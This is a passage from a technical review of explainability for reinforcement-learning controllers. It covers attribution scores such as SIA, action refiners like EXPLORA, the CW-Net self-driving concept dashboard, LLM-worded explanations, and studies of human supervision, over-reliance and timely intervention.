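$$P_k(a\mid s_k)=\frac{\text{count}(a,s_k)}{\text{count}(s_k)}$$

The baseline $P_\emptyset(a)$ is the average of these distributions over all the measurements. The score is

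$$IS_k=\delta(a_t,a_k^*)\sum_a P_k(a\mid s_k)\,\ln\frac{P_k(a\mid s_k)}{P_\emptyset(a)}$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The alignment weight $\delta$ equals 1 if the controller's action $a_t$ matches $a_k^*$, the most common action for that symbol, and shrinks as the difference between the two actions grows.

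The whole SIA procedure took 0.65 ms on average on the video controller, which has the most inputs. Jabbari and colleagues measured 141 ms for SHAP and 159 ms for LIME on the same task. All three are fast enough for a one-second control loop, but only SIA is fast enough for a loop of tens of milliseconds. The difference matters little to a person watching the braking vehicle, because the vehicle travels only 1.1 m in 141 ms and reading the explanation takes much longer. It matters more for non-interference, because SIA leaves the processor almost free.

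The speed comes from never running the policy, but it also limits what the score can mean. A few small cases with two possible actions show how the score behaves before alignment weighting:

| Each measurement's recorded shares of the two actions | Scores in nats |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.116 and 0.087 |
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.060, 0.060 and 0.167 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0 and 0 |
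| (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.288 and 0.144 |

In the first row, the second measurement doesn't help predict which of the two actions the controller will take, yet it gets 43 per cent of the total credit. It gets this credit because it differs from the average of the two measurements. If the controller takes each action half the time overall, using those shares as the baseline would give the two measurements scores of 0.368 and 0, which seems a better description. The alignment weight may not correct the error, because the two actions are equally common at (0.5, 0.5) and the weight depends on how the software breaks the tie.

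Adding a near-copy of the informative measurement makes the result worse. In the second row, the uninformative measurement's score is almost three times that of either other measurement, because the baseline has moved towards those two. Network measurements such as bandwidth and throughput often rise and fall together, so this could easily happen in practice.

The third row could describe a controller that lowers the video quality whenever exactly one of two measurements is high. The two measurements together determine the action, but either one alone leaves both actions equally likely, so each measurement scores zero. Keeping a separate graph for each measurement saves memory but misses such combinations.

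The score also uses observed frequencies, so it cannot distinguish an input the network uses from one that is only correlated with that input. In one run of the antenna scheduler, the score for the data delivered to a group of users rose to nearly 0.8 after deliveries fell to "very low", and the scheduler then gave the group more capacity. Jabbari and colleagues call this a causal chain. The rise in the score is a useful alert, but confirming that low deliveries caused the change would require probing the network.

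Besides being fast, counting means that SIA never feeds the policy an impossible state, cannot corrupt the policy's memory, and works when the supplier withholds the network. SIA has not been tested on real-valued actions, since all three test controllers choose from finite sets. For the braking rule, an engineer would first have to sort decelerations into bands.

### Sparse counts and wrong forecasts

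The graphs start almost empty. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this cold start and suggest filling the graphs from earlier recordings. They also found that fewer than three levels per measurement made the explanations too general, while more than seven prolonged the cold start.

Early scores can be misleading as well as missing. The last row of the table shows a symbol that has occurred only once, so a single action has a recorded share of 100 per cent. Its score of 0.288 is more than twice the score for the well-documented shares (0.9, 0.1) in the first row. If SIA adds the current decision to the counts before computing the score, as the published order of steps suggests, the alignment weight is also at its maximum. A display should therefore show how many observations support each score, or hide scores based on very few.

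A policy update creates a similar problem. The published formula weights old and new counts equally. If a symbol occurred 10,000 times under the old policy, it must occur another 10,000 times before half the evidence comes from the new policy. An operator who knows about the update can reset the graphs, which brings back the cold start, or rebuild them by running the new policy on recorded inputs.

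Forecast errors affect the trend labels, but Jabbari and colleagues argue that using symbols limits the effect of moderate errors, because a slightly wrong forecast usually stays in the same band. Judging by their own figures, this protection seems limited. The forecaster they chose for the redesigned video controller was wrong by 20 per cent on average. In their throughput example, the "high" band runs from 13.8 to 18.2 megabits, so a 20 per cent error around 15.7 could put the forecast in the band above or below.

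### When the explainer changes the action

SIA includes an optional module, the action refiner, that uses the same graphs to replace some of the controller's actions. For each measurement with a forecast, it looks up the change from the current symbol to the predicted one and finds the action with the highest average reward for that change. If this reward exceeds the reward for the controller's action by more than a threshold (3 per cent in the tests), the refiner substitutes the other action. The check takes 0.33 ms.

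The refiner raised the total reward of the capacity-sharing controller by 25.7 per cent and that of the antenna scheduler by 12.0 per cent, without retraining either. These are large gains, but the module no longer explains the original decisions. It is also biased against unfamiliar actions. If the controller picks an action with no record for the current symbol, the published procedure gives that action a reward of zero, which makes an override likely wherever rewards are normally positive.

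Average rewards can also favour a shortsighted choice. In the earlier comparison of braking and coasting, coasting brought no penalty in the first second but a large penalty afterwards. A refiner whose graphs stored only the immediate reward would choose to coast.

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) had already combined explanation and control for an O-RAN network. The controller decides how much radio capacity each of three types of traffic gets and in what order to serve the users. A separate network first compresses the measurements, so SHAP can explain the controller only in terms of compressed numbers that mean nothing to an operator. EXPLORA instead builds a graph with a node for each action, which stores the throughput and the amount of waiting data measured afterwards, and links between consecutive actions. A small decision tree then summarises what different changes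 of action tend to achieve. For example, one controller held throughput steady by keeping the capacity shares and changing only the order of service.

Building the graph and the explanations for a whole experiment took 2.3 s on average, compared with 26 hours for SHAP. Experts can study plots of every change, and other users get the tree and a short table.

EXPLORA steers the controller by comparing the expected reward of a proposed action with the average over the last 10 or 20 steps. If the proposal looks worse, EXPLORA searches the actions that have previously followed the last action and may substitute a better one. This raised the median transmission rate by 4 per cent and improved the tail of the distribution by 10 per cent. In Jabbari and colleagues' comparison on the capacity-sharing task, EXPLORA raised the reward by only 1.8 per cent. *SymbXRL* (2026), a related explainer for mobile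 networks, also uses its symbols to steer actions.

Fiandrino and colleagues report that EXPLORA's steering changed actions about 63 per cent of the time with a history of 10 steps and 59 per cent with 20. At that rate, EXPLORA is effectively a second controller. It also sits in the control path, because the network routes every command through it. Even if it forwarded each command unchanged, it would add some delay, and a fault in it could stop commands from arriving.

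Steering also affects later explanations, because once the graph records the substituted actions, its statistics describe the combined behavior of the controller and the refiner. An operator who wants to understand the controller alone has to log its proposed actions separately.

### Building the explanation into the policy

Attributions can also influence a policy during training. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, present RSA2C, a method whose policy chooses actions by comparing the current state with a stored set of examples. It measures the similarity between a state $s$ and an example $s'$ as

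$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-s'_i)^2\Big)$$

where the weight $w_i$ comes from the Shapley value of input $i$ in the critic's estimate of future reward. A difference in an important input therefore separates two states more than the same difference in a minor one. The method recomputes the weights as training proceeds.

On a task that involves swinging up a pendulum, this made a large difference. RSA2C scored about −140, where zero is the best possible, while versions with equal weights or no attributions scored about −690 and −720. The comparison with SAC, a standard neural-network method, depends on the task:

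| Task | RSA2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 3 inputs | about −140 | −161 |
| Two-legged walker | 276 to 279 | 314 |
| Four-legged "Ant", 105 inputs | about 950 to 980 | about 3,764 |

RSA2C coped better than SAC with strong noise in the walker's inputs. On the Ant task, its reward quickly levelled off at about a quarter of SAC's, and the attributions hardly helped. The researchers think this is because the method has difficulty with many inputs. The weights also explain the critic's prediction, and Beechey and colleagues warned that this is not the same as explaining the choice of action.

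Another approach gives the policy a readable intermediate step. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot whose network first outputs two numbers, one for safety and one for efficiency. Fuzzy rules turn these into weights for five goals, such as avoiding collisions and limiting turns. At the start of one trip, safety was 0.46 and efficiency was 0.54. When the robot was close to both the target and some obstacles, safety was 0.76 and efficiency was 0.24, which is consistent with moving cautiously.

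The two numbers are part of the policy, so they change with it when the robot learns a new environment. After learning four environments in turn, the robot still succeeded in 89 to 100 per cent of attempts in each. An older method without protection against forgetting fell to between 42 and 80 per cent. The trained robot also reached its targets in two real test areas.

The readable part gives only a limited explanation of the robot's movements. A neural network chooses the final movement from the two numbers, a compressed version of the laser readings, and the robot's own state, so the two numbers could have little effect on the choice. The five goal weights shape the reward during training, but the finished policy doesn't use them to choose actions. At run time they are only a more detailed version of the two numbers.

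One of Qin and Zhao's experiments shows that good performance does not guarantee meaningful labels. They trained a version that imitated a demonstrator throughout, and it succeeded about as often in a narrow corridor, but its numbers always favoured safety, even where efficiency would have suited the corridor better. A direct test would be to change only the safety number and see whether the robot slows down. Qin and Zhao also concede that their design is relatively complex.

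### Redesign, or leave the controller alone?

Redesigning a controller can remove a fault that an explainer can only reveal. SIA's statistics suggested that the video controller was misreading its inputs. The bandwidth list contained three past values, the current one and four forecasts, while the throughput list contained seven past values and the current one. The controller seemed to treat similar positions in both lists as the most useful. Jabbari and colleagues gave all the lists the same layout and retrained the controller. Its average bitrate was then 9.0 per cent higher than that of the version without forecasts, compared with 1.8 per cent higher before the redesign. They also added forecasts of throughput and delay and changed the forecaster, so the layout may account for only part of the gain.

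The antenna scheduler had a different fault. Its reward included a fairness measure based on cumulative totals. Once those totals were large, the measure barely changed, so the reward gave the scheduler little incentive to be fair at any one moment. A refiner can override some of the resulting decisions, but only a new reward and retraining would correct the policy itself.

One reason to leave a validated controller unchanged is that its safety tests apply to a particular network with particular timing, so a redesigned or steered controller needs new tests. Retraining can also be slow. Fiandrino and colleagues spent two and a half months collecting data for the O-RAN controllers, although the training itself took only 10 to 15 hours. An operator without the reward function or a simulator may be unable to retrain at all.

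For a controller already in service, it is better to start with an explainer on separate hardware that cannot send commands. A refiner can run there too, recording the actions it would have chosen. The log would show how often the refiner disagrees with the controller, but not whether its choices would have worked better, because they were never carried out. The next step is to test those choices in a simulator, and a refiner that passes should go through the same approval as any other new controller. For a controller still in development, the case for a readable design is stronger, since there are no completed safety tests to repeat.

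Non-interference restricts only the explainer, so engineers can still intervene. If a forecast shows that the controller will release the brakes 5 m from the line, the operator should take the controller out of service, however many tests it has passed.

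## Delivering explanations to people in time to use them

In a moving vehicle, a supervisor has only seconds to act on a forecast that the controller will release the brakes 5 m from the line. If the forecast arrives when the vehicle is 20 m from the line, the brakes will release 2.5 s later, and the supervisor then has one more second to begin emergency braking. Every step between the forecast and the pedal has to fit into those 3.5 s:

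$$t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{wait}}+t_{\text{read}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{move}}\le 3.5\ \text{s}$$

Here $t_{\text{wait}}$ is how long the message waits for its turn on the display. Suppose the supervisor needs 1 s to decide and move a foot. At four words a second, the warning "Brakes will release 5 m before line" takes 1.75 s to read, which leaves 0.75 s for computing and waiting.

### Choosing what to show and when

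An explanation computed in a millisecond can still be useless if it changes at every step, as the Shapley values did during an ordinary stop. Even a display that named only the input with the larger Shapley value would switch from "speed" to "distance" after 0.8 s.

The explainer must therefore omit most of its results. One rule is to mention only what is unusual. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to completed plans in which a person and a robot inspect parts together. For each property of a plan, such as its duration, the method finds the narrowest interval that contains a chosen share of past values. Values outside the interval are atypical, and one atypical property makes the whole plan atypical.

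The same rule could work for braking. Suppose the hardest braking in each of ten earlier stops was 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.2 m/s². The narrowest interval containing eight of them runs from 1.4 to 1.8, so the explainer would ignore a stop at 1.6 and mention one at 2.3. But the rule compares a controller only with its own past. If a controller always brakes dangerously late, the explainer would treat late braking as typical and never mention it.

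The explainer also needs a rule for when to show a message. An event trigger shows one only when a chosen quantity crosses a threshold, and the choice of quantity matters a great deal:

| Rule for showing a message | Ordinary stop | Lorry backs up to the line after 1 s | Brakes release 5 m from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | ten a second | ten a second | ten a second |
| Braking changes by more than 0.3 m/s² | at the start | at the start and at 1 s | at the start and at 2.5 s |
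| Forecast predicts crossing the stopping point at more than 0.5 m/s | none | none | at the start |

The braking trigger reports the fault when it happens, which leaves the supervisor 1 s. Deciding and moving take all of that time, so the supervisor can't read an explanation. The forecast trigger gives the full 3.5 s, but it doesn't fire when the vehicle brakes harder for the lorry, because the controller can handle that situation. A supervisor startled by the harder braking would get no explanation, so a display probably needs both triggers.

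A message must also stay visible long enough to read. If the first message stays on the display for 3 s, the message about the lorry, ready at 1 s, can't appear until 3 s, when the vehicle has already slowed to about 1.7 m/s. Letting urgent messages interrupt others solves this, as long as few messages count as urgent.

Summaries are quicker to read because they leave out detail. "Braking steadily, stopping at the line" describes the whole manoeuvre and stays true throughout an ordinary stop. But a summary based on the average braking over 3 s would hardly change if the brake failed for a single step, because the average would fall only from 1.6 to 1.55 m/s².

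### Language models as the wording stage

A language model can turn an explainer's numbers into a sentence and answer follow-up questions. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a system for trained reinforcement learning controllers. They tested it on a continuous control task, in which the controller sets the voltages of two pumps to hold the water levels in a group of connected tanks.

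The system gives five roles to copies of the language model GPT-4.1. A coordinator reads the user's question and chooses an explanation tool, and an explainer describes the tool's output in words. If the question needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests fixes. The tools compute Shapley-based attributions, simulate the future and split the expected return by time and reward component, or compare the controller with an alternative. The system chose the right tool for 96.7 per cent of questions.

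That figure measures only the first step. Even with a well-chosen tool, an explanation can be false if the tool's output misrepresents the policy or the wording misrepresents the output. Given contributions of −0.9 for speed and −0.5 for distance, a language model might write that the vehicle is braking mainly because of its speed, but it could write just as fluently that the vehicle has noticed a pedestrian, which the output does not show. The evaluator in TalkToAgent checks the generated code, not the explainer's sentences. A simple program could catch some invented claims by rejecting any sentence that mentions an input or number missing from the tool's output. Fixed sentences with blanks, which Alabdulkarim and colleagues used for their Experiential Explanations, avoid most of the problem but cannot answer unexpected questions.

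Language models also have to translate vague words into numbers, and the result may not be what the user meant. TalkToAgent lets a user ask what would have happened if the controller had been more "conservative" or "aggressive". It then replaces the recorded actions $a_t$ with

$$a'_t=a'_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a'_{t-1})$$

where the language model chooses $\alpha$. Values between 0 and 1 make the actions change more gradually, which is how the system interprets "conservative", and values above 1 exaggerate each change. For pumps, gradual changes are a reasonable meaning of the word. For the braking vehicle, they are dangerous. When the lorry backs up to the line, the rule increases its braking from 1.6 to 2.3 m/s² at once. With $\alpha=0.1$, the "conservative" version would increase it slowly and stop about 1.3 m too late. A supervisor who asked for a more cautious alternative would probably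 have meant braking earlier.

Even a simple question to TalkToAgent requires at least two sequential language-model calls, one to choose the tool and one to describe the result. A question that needs code requires more calls, and each failed attempt adds another round. That delay is probably acceptable for someone watching water levels, but it is too long for someone in the braking vehicle.

Waiting matters even less for the robot explanations of Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, which compare plans after the robot has carried them out. Their system generates a long, logically correct account from a knowledge base, and a language model then shortens it. In automatic measurements, the results were shorter and easier to read than the originals and stayed close to them in meaning. Closeness in meaning is a useful check on the rewriting, but it does not test whether anyone understood the robot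 better.

### A guide robot that speaks every few seconds

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot that leads a person along a corridor while a small, fast language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes nearby obstacles and the route ahead. The model is instructed to keep each message to at most eight words, and a loudspeaker reads it aloud. The robot follows a route from conventional planning software, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the model can read the next part of the route directly from the planner.

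Twelve people took part. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each walked six times, twice under each of three conditions, and rated the explanations and their trust in the robot from 1 to 5 after every walk.

| Information given to the language model | Interval between calls | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, one camera frame | 3 s | 3.30 | – |
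| Obstacles and route, one frame | 3 s | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Obstacles and route, four frames | 2 s | 3.26 | 3.49 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference among these overall scores was that participants were more satisfied with the second condition than with the third. Young and colleagues conclude that moderately frequent messages work better than frequent ones. The third condition also used more camera frames, so the interval may not be the only cause. Their explanation is still plausible, because eight words take 3.2 s at an ordinary speaking pace of about 2.5 words a second, and full-length messages every 2 s would leave the listener no silence. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded by the faster messages, so a rate chosen from the reactions of sighted people in masks may be wrong for the people the robot is meant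 to help.

Satisfaction and trust were strongly correlated (0.949). The same people rated both in questionnaires after the same walks, so the correlation does not show that better explanations led to justified trust. The system sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and some participants bumped into walls or beams that the robot had failed to detect. The two participants who were blind or visually impaired still said that the definite tone of the messages made them more comfortable. Language models produce that tone whether or not the message is correct, so a guide that sounds certain could encourage people to follow it when they should stop.

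### Concepts on a self-driving car's dashboard

Short labels take less time to read than sentences. In September 2026, researchers at the self-driving company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published tests of a dashboard that shows labels such as "Close to another vehicle" with percentages beside them. Their primary paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026), describes a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net.

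The original planner considers 146 candidate paths. For each path $\tau$, a neural network combines the path with a description $h$ of the scene into a list of numbers $E(h,\tau)$, and a final layer turns this list into a score. The car follows the path with the highest score. Motional trained the planner by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from 80 hours of human driving what a good driver's reward would be. CW-Net replaces the final layer with a classifier $C$, which estimates how far each of eight or ten labelled concepts applies, and a new scoring layer $R'$ that receives only those estimates:

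$$\hat\tau=\arg\max_{\tau} R'\big(C(E(h,\tau))\big)$$

The researchers trained the new layers to recognise the concepts and choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the two versions' driving scores differed by less than 1 per cent. They may still make different decisions, so CW-Net does not meet the non-interference requirement. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the method as leaving the original model unaltered, which is true of most of the network but not its last layer.

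Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the scores depend only on the concepts. That dependence guarantees that the displayed numbers influence the choice of path, but not that the labels are accurate. On driving data not used in training, the classifier's average precision was 23 per cent, so most of its positive detections were wrong. For cyclists, its combined score for precision and completeness was close to zero. Kenny and colleagues argue that poorly recognised concepts may reveal what the planner has failed to learn. That helps an engineer with time to investigate, but a driver needs to know which labels are accurate.

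They tested the system in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver, an engineer and a researcher on board. Three surprising events occurred:

- The car kept stopping before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
- The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped.
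- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more cautious and began later tests at lower speeds. The researchers then found that the planner received no data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had stopped the car.

The cone test is the most convincing because removing the cone directly refuted the driver's explanation. The evidence from the parked vehicles is a little weaker than the method's description suggests, because the researchers used a version in which the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer and does not influence the choice of path. This version would be easier to add to a validated controller, but its labels are not causally faithful by design.

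The cyclist test exposed the most serious fault and also shows the limits of the display. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who co-wrote the paper, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. In this test, the emergency system braked the car without a concept triggering it. An explainer attached to the planner cannot explain an action by another part of the vehicle, although a mismatch between the labels and the car's behaviour can warn the driver that something else is in control.

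### Testing the labels on more people

In a follow-up study, 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three events. They chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the situation were different. They then watched the recordings again with the concept labels and answered the same questions. Beliefs about the reason improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others, counting people who became more confident in an answer that was already right. People whose beliefs improved tended to predict better too. Some of the gain could come from the second viewing, because no group watched twice without labels.

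A larger study did have a comparison group. Of the 99 people whose answers counted, 51 saw concept labels and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip the screen went black, and participants answered six questions about what the car had perceived, why it had acted as it did and what it would do in a changed situation. For surprising events, the labels improved answers to all three kinds of question, by 1.29 standard deviations for perception, 1.00 for the reason and 0.61 for the prediction. For unsurprising events, none of the differences was statistically significant, although the group with labels did about half a standard deviation worse on the reason.

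The clips came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove the car for safety while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the human driving resembled what the planner had done on the track. The car in these clips stopped because the person braked, so the reason participants had to identify was not the actual cause. The study is good evidence that people can understand and use the labels, but weaker evidence that the labels help them understand a planner that is in control.

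None of these tests measured whether a driver could read the display and take over in time. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers note on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must not distract them. The driver on the track had that time because the same event happened repeatedly and the driver could change the conditions between attempts.

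### Satisfaction, prediction, intervention and over-reliance

People can like an explanation without benefiting from it. A supervisor may be satisfied with "Stopping at the line" because it is clear and reassuring, but still not predict correctly whether the vehicle will stop. The supervisor may also intervene badly, either by not braking when the controller is about to fail or by interfering when it isn't. Or they may over-rely on the controller, accepting a wrong decision that they would, or should, have overruled.

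A single score for correct decisions can hide over-reliance. Suppose a controller makes 100 stops and fails in 10 of them, and a reassuring explanation makes its supervisor less inclined to take over:

| | Failures caught | Needless takeovers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87 |
| With explanations | 3 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 93 |

With the explanations, the supervisor makes more correct decisions but misses seven failures instead of four. A study therefore has to report missed failures and needless takeovers separately.

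Most studies measure satisfaction or prediction. Alabdulkarim and colleagues measured prediction and Nashed and colleagues measured opinions, but neither group had people supervise a controller while it ran. The studies in this section compare as follows:

| Study | Running system | Satisfaction or trust | Prediction | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues, private track | yes | no | yes | only the speed at which the driver started the cyclist tests |
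| Kenny and colleagues, 39 people online | no | no | yes | no |
| Kenny and colleagues, 99 people online | no | no | yes | no |
| Young and colleagues, 12 people | yes | yes | no | no |

None of these studies measured over-reliance. The cyclist test comes closest, since the display rightly made the driver less willing to rely on the car. But it did not cover the opposite case, in which a wrong but reassuring label makes a driver stay passive.

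Air traffic control is a promising place to study these questions, because trained professionals already supervise many moving vehicles and have more time than a driver. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to choose routes around no-fly zones in a simplified simulator. As a first attempt at explaining the agent's choices, they used a saliency map, which marks the inputs that most influenced a choice. Like other feature attributions, the map does not show the consequences of taking the new route.

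Researchers have also tested other explanations on air traffic controllers, using decision aids that are not necessarily based on reinforcement learning. Boonsong, Hilburn and colleagues had 34 controllers resolve simulated conflicts between aircraft with help from a transparent machine-learning aid adapted to each controller. *Examining Decision Making in Air Traffic Control* compared three levels of explanation with 10 experienced controllers and 11 students. Cartocci (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, examined how expertise changes the effect of heat maps on workload, acceptance and willingness to use the system. Workload matters because a controller who is busy reading an explanation has less attention left for the aircraft. Acceptance is harder to interpret, because a controller who accepts every recommendation will also accept the bad ones.

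A driving simulator could test whether explanations help people intervene in time. Participants would supervise the braking vehicle through 200 stops, and the brake-release fault would occur in 10 of them, chosen at random. Some participants would see explanations and others only speed and distance. The researchers would count how often each person started emergency braking in time, and how often they took over from a controller that was working. To measure over-reliance, the display would show "Stopping at the line" in some of the faulty stops. At five seconds a stop, the driving would take about 17 minutes. The results would probably be too optimistic, because a controller approved for the road should fail far less than once in 20 stops. A supervisor who has not seen a failure for months will be slower to act on a warning than a participant who saw one a minute ago.
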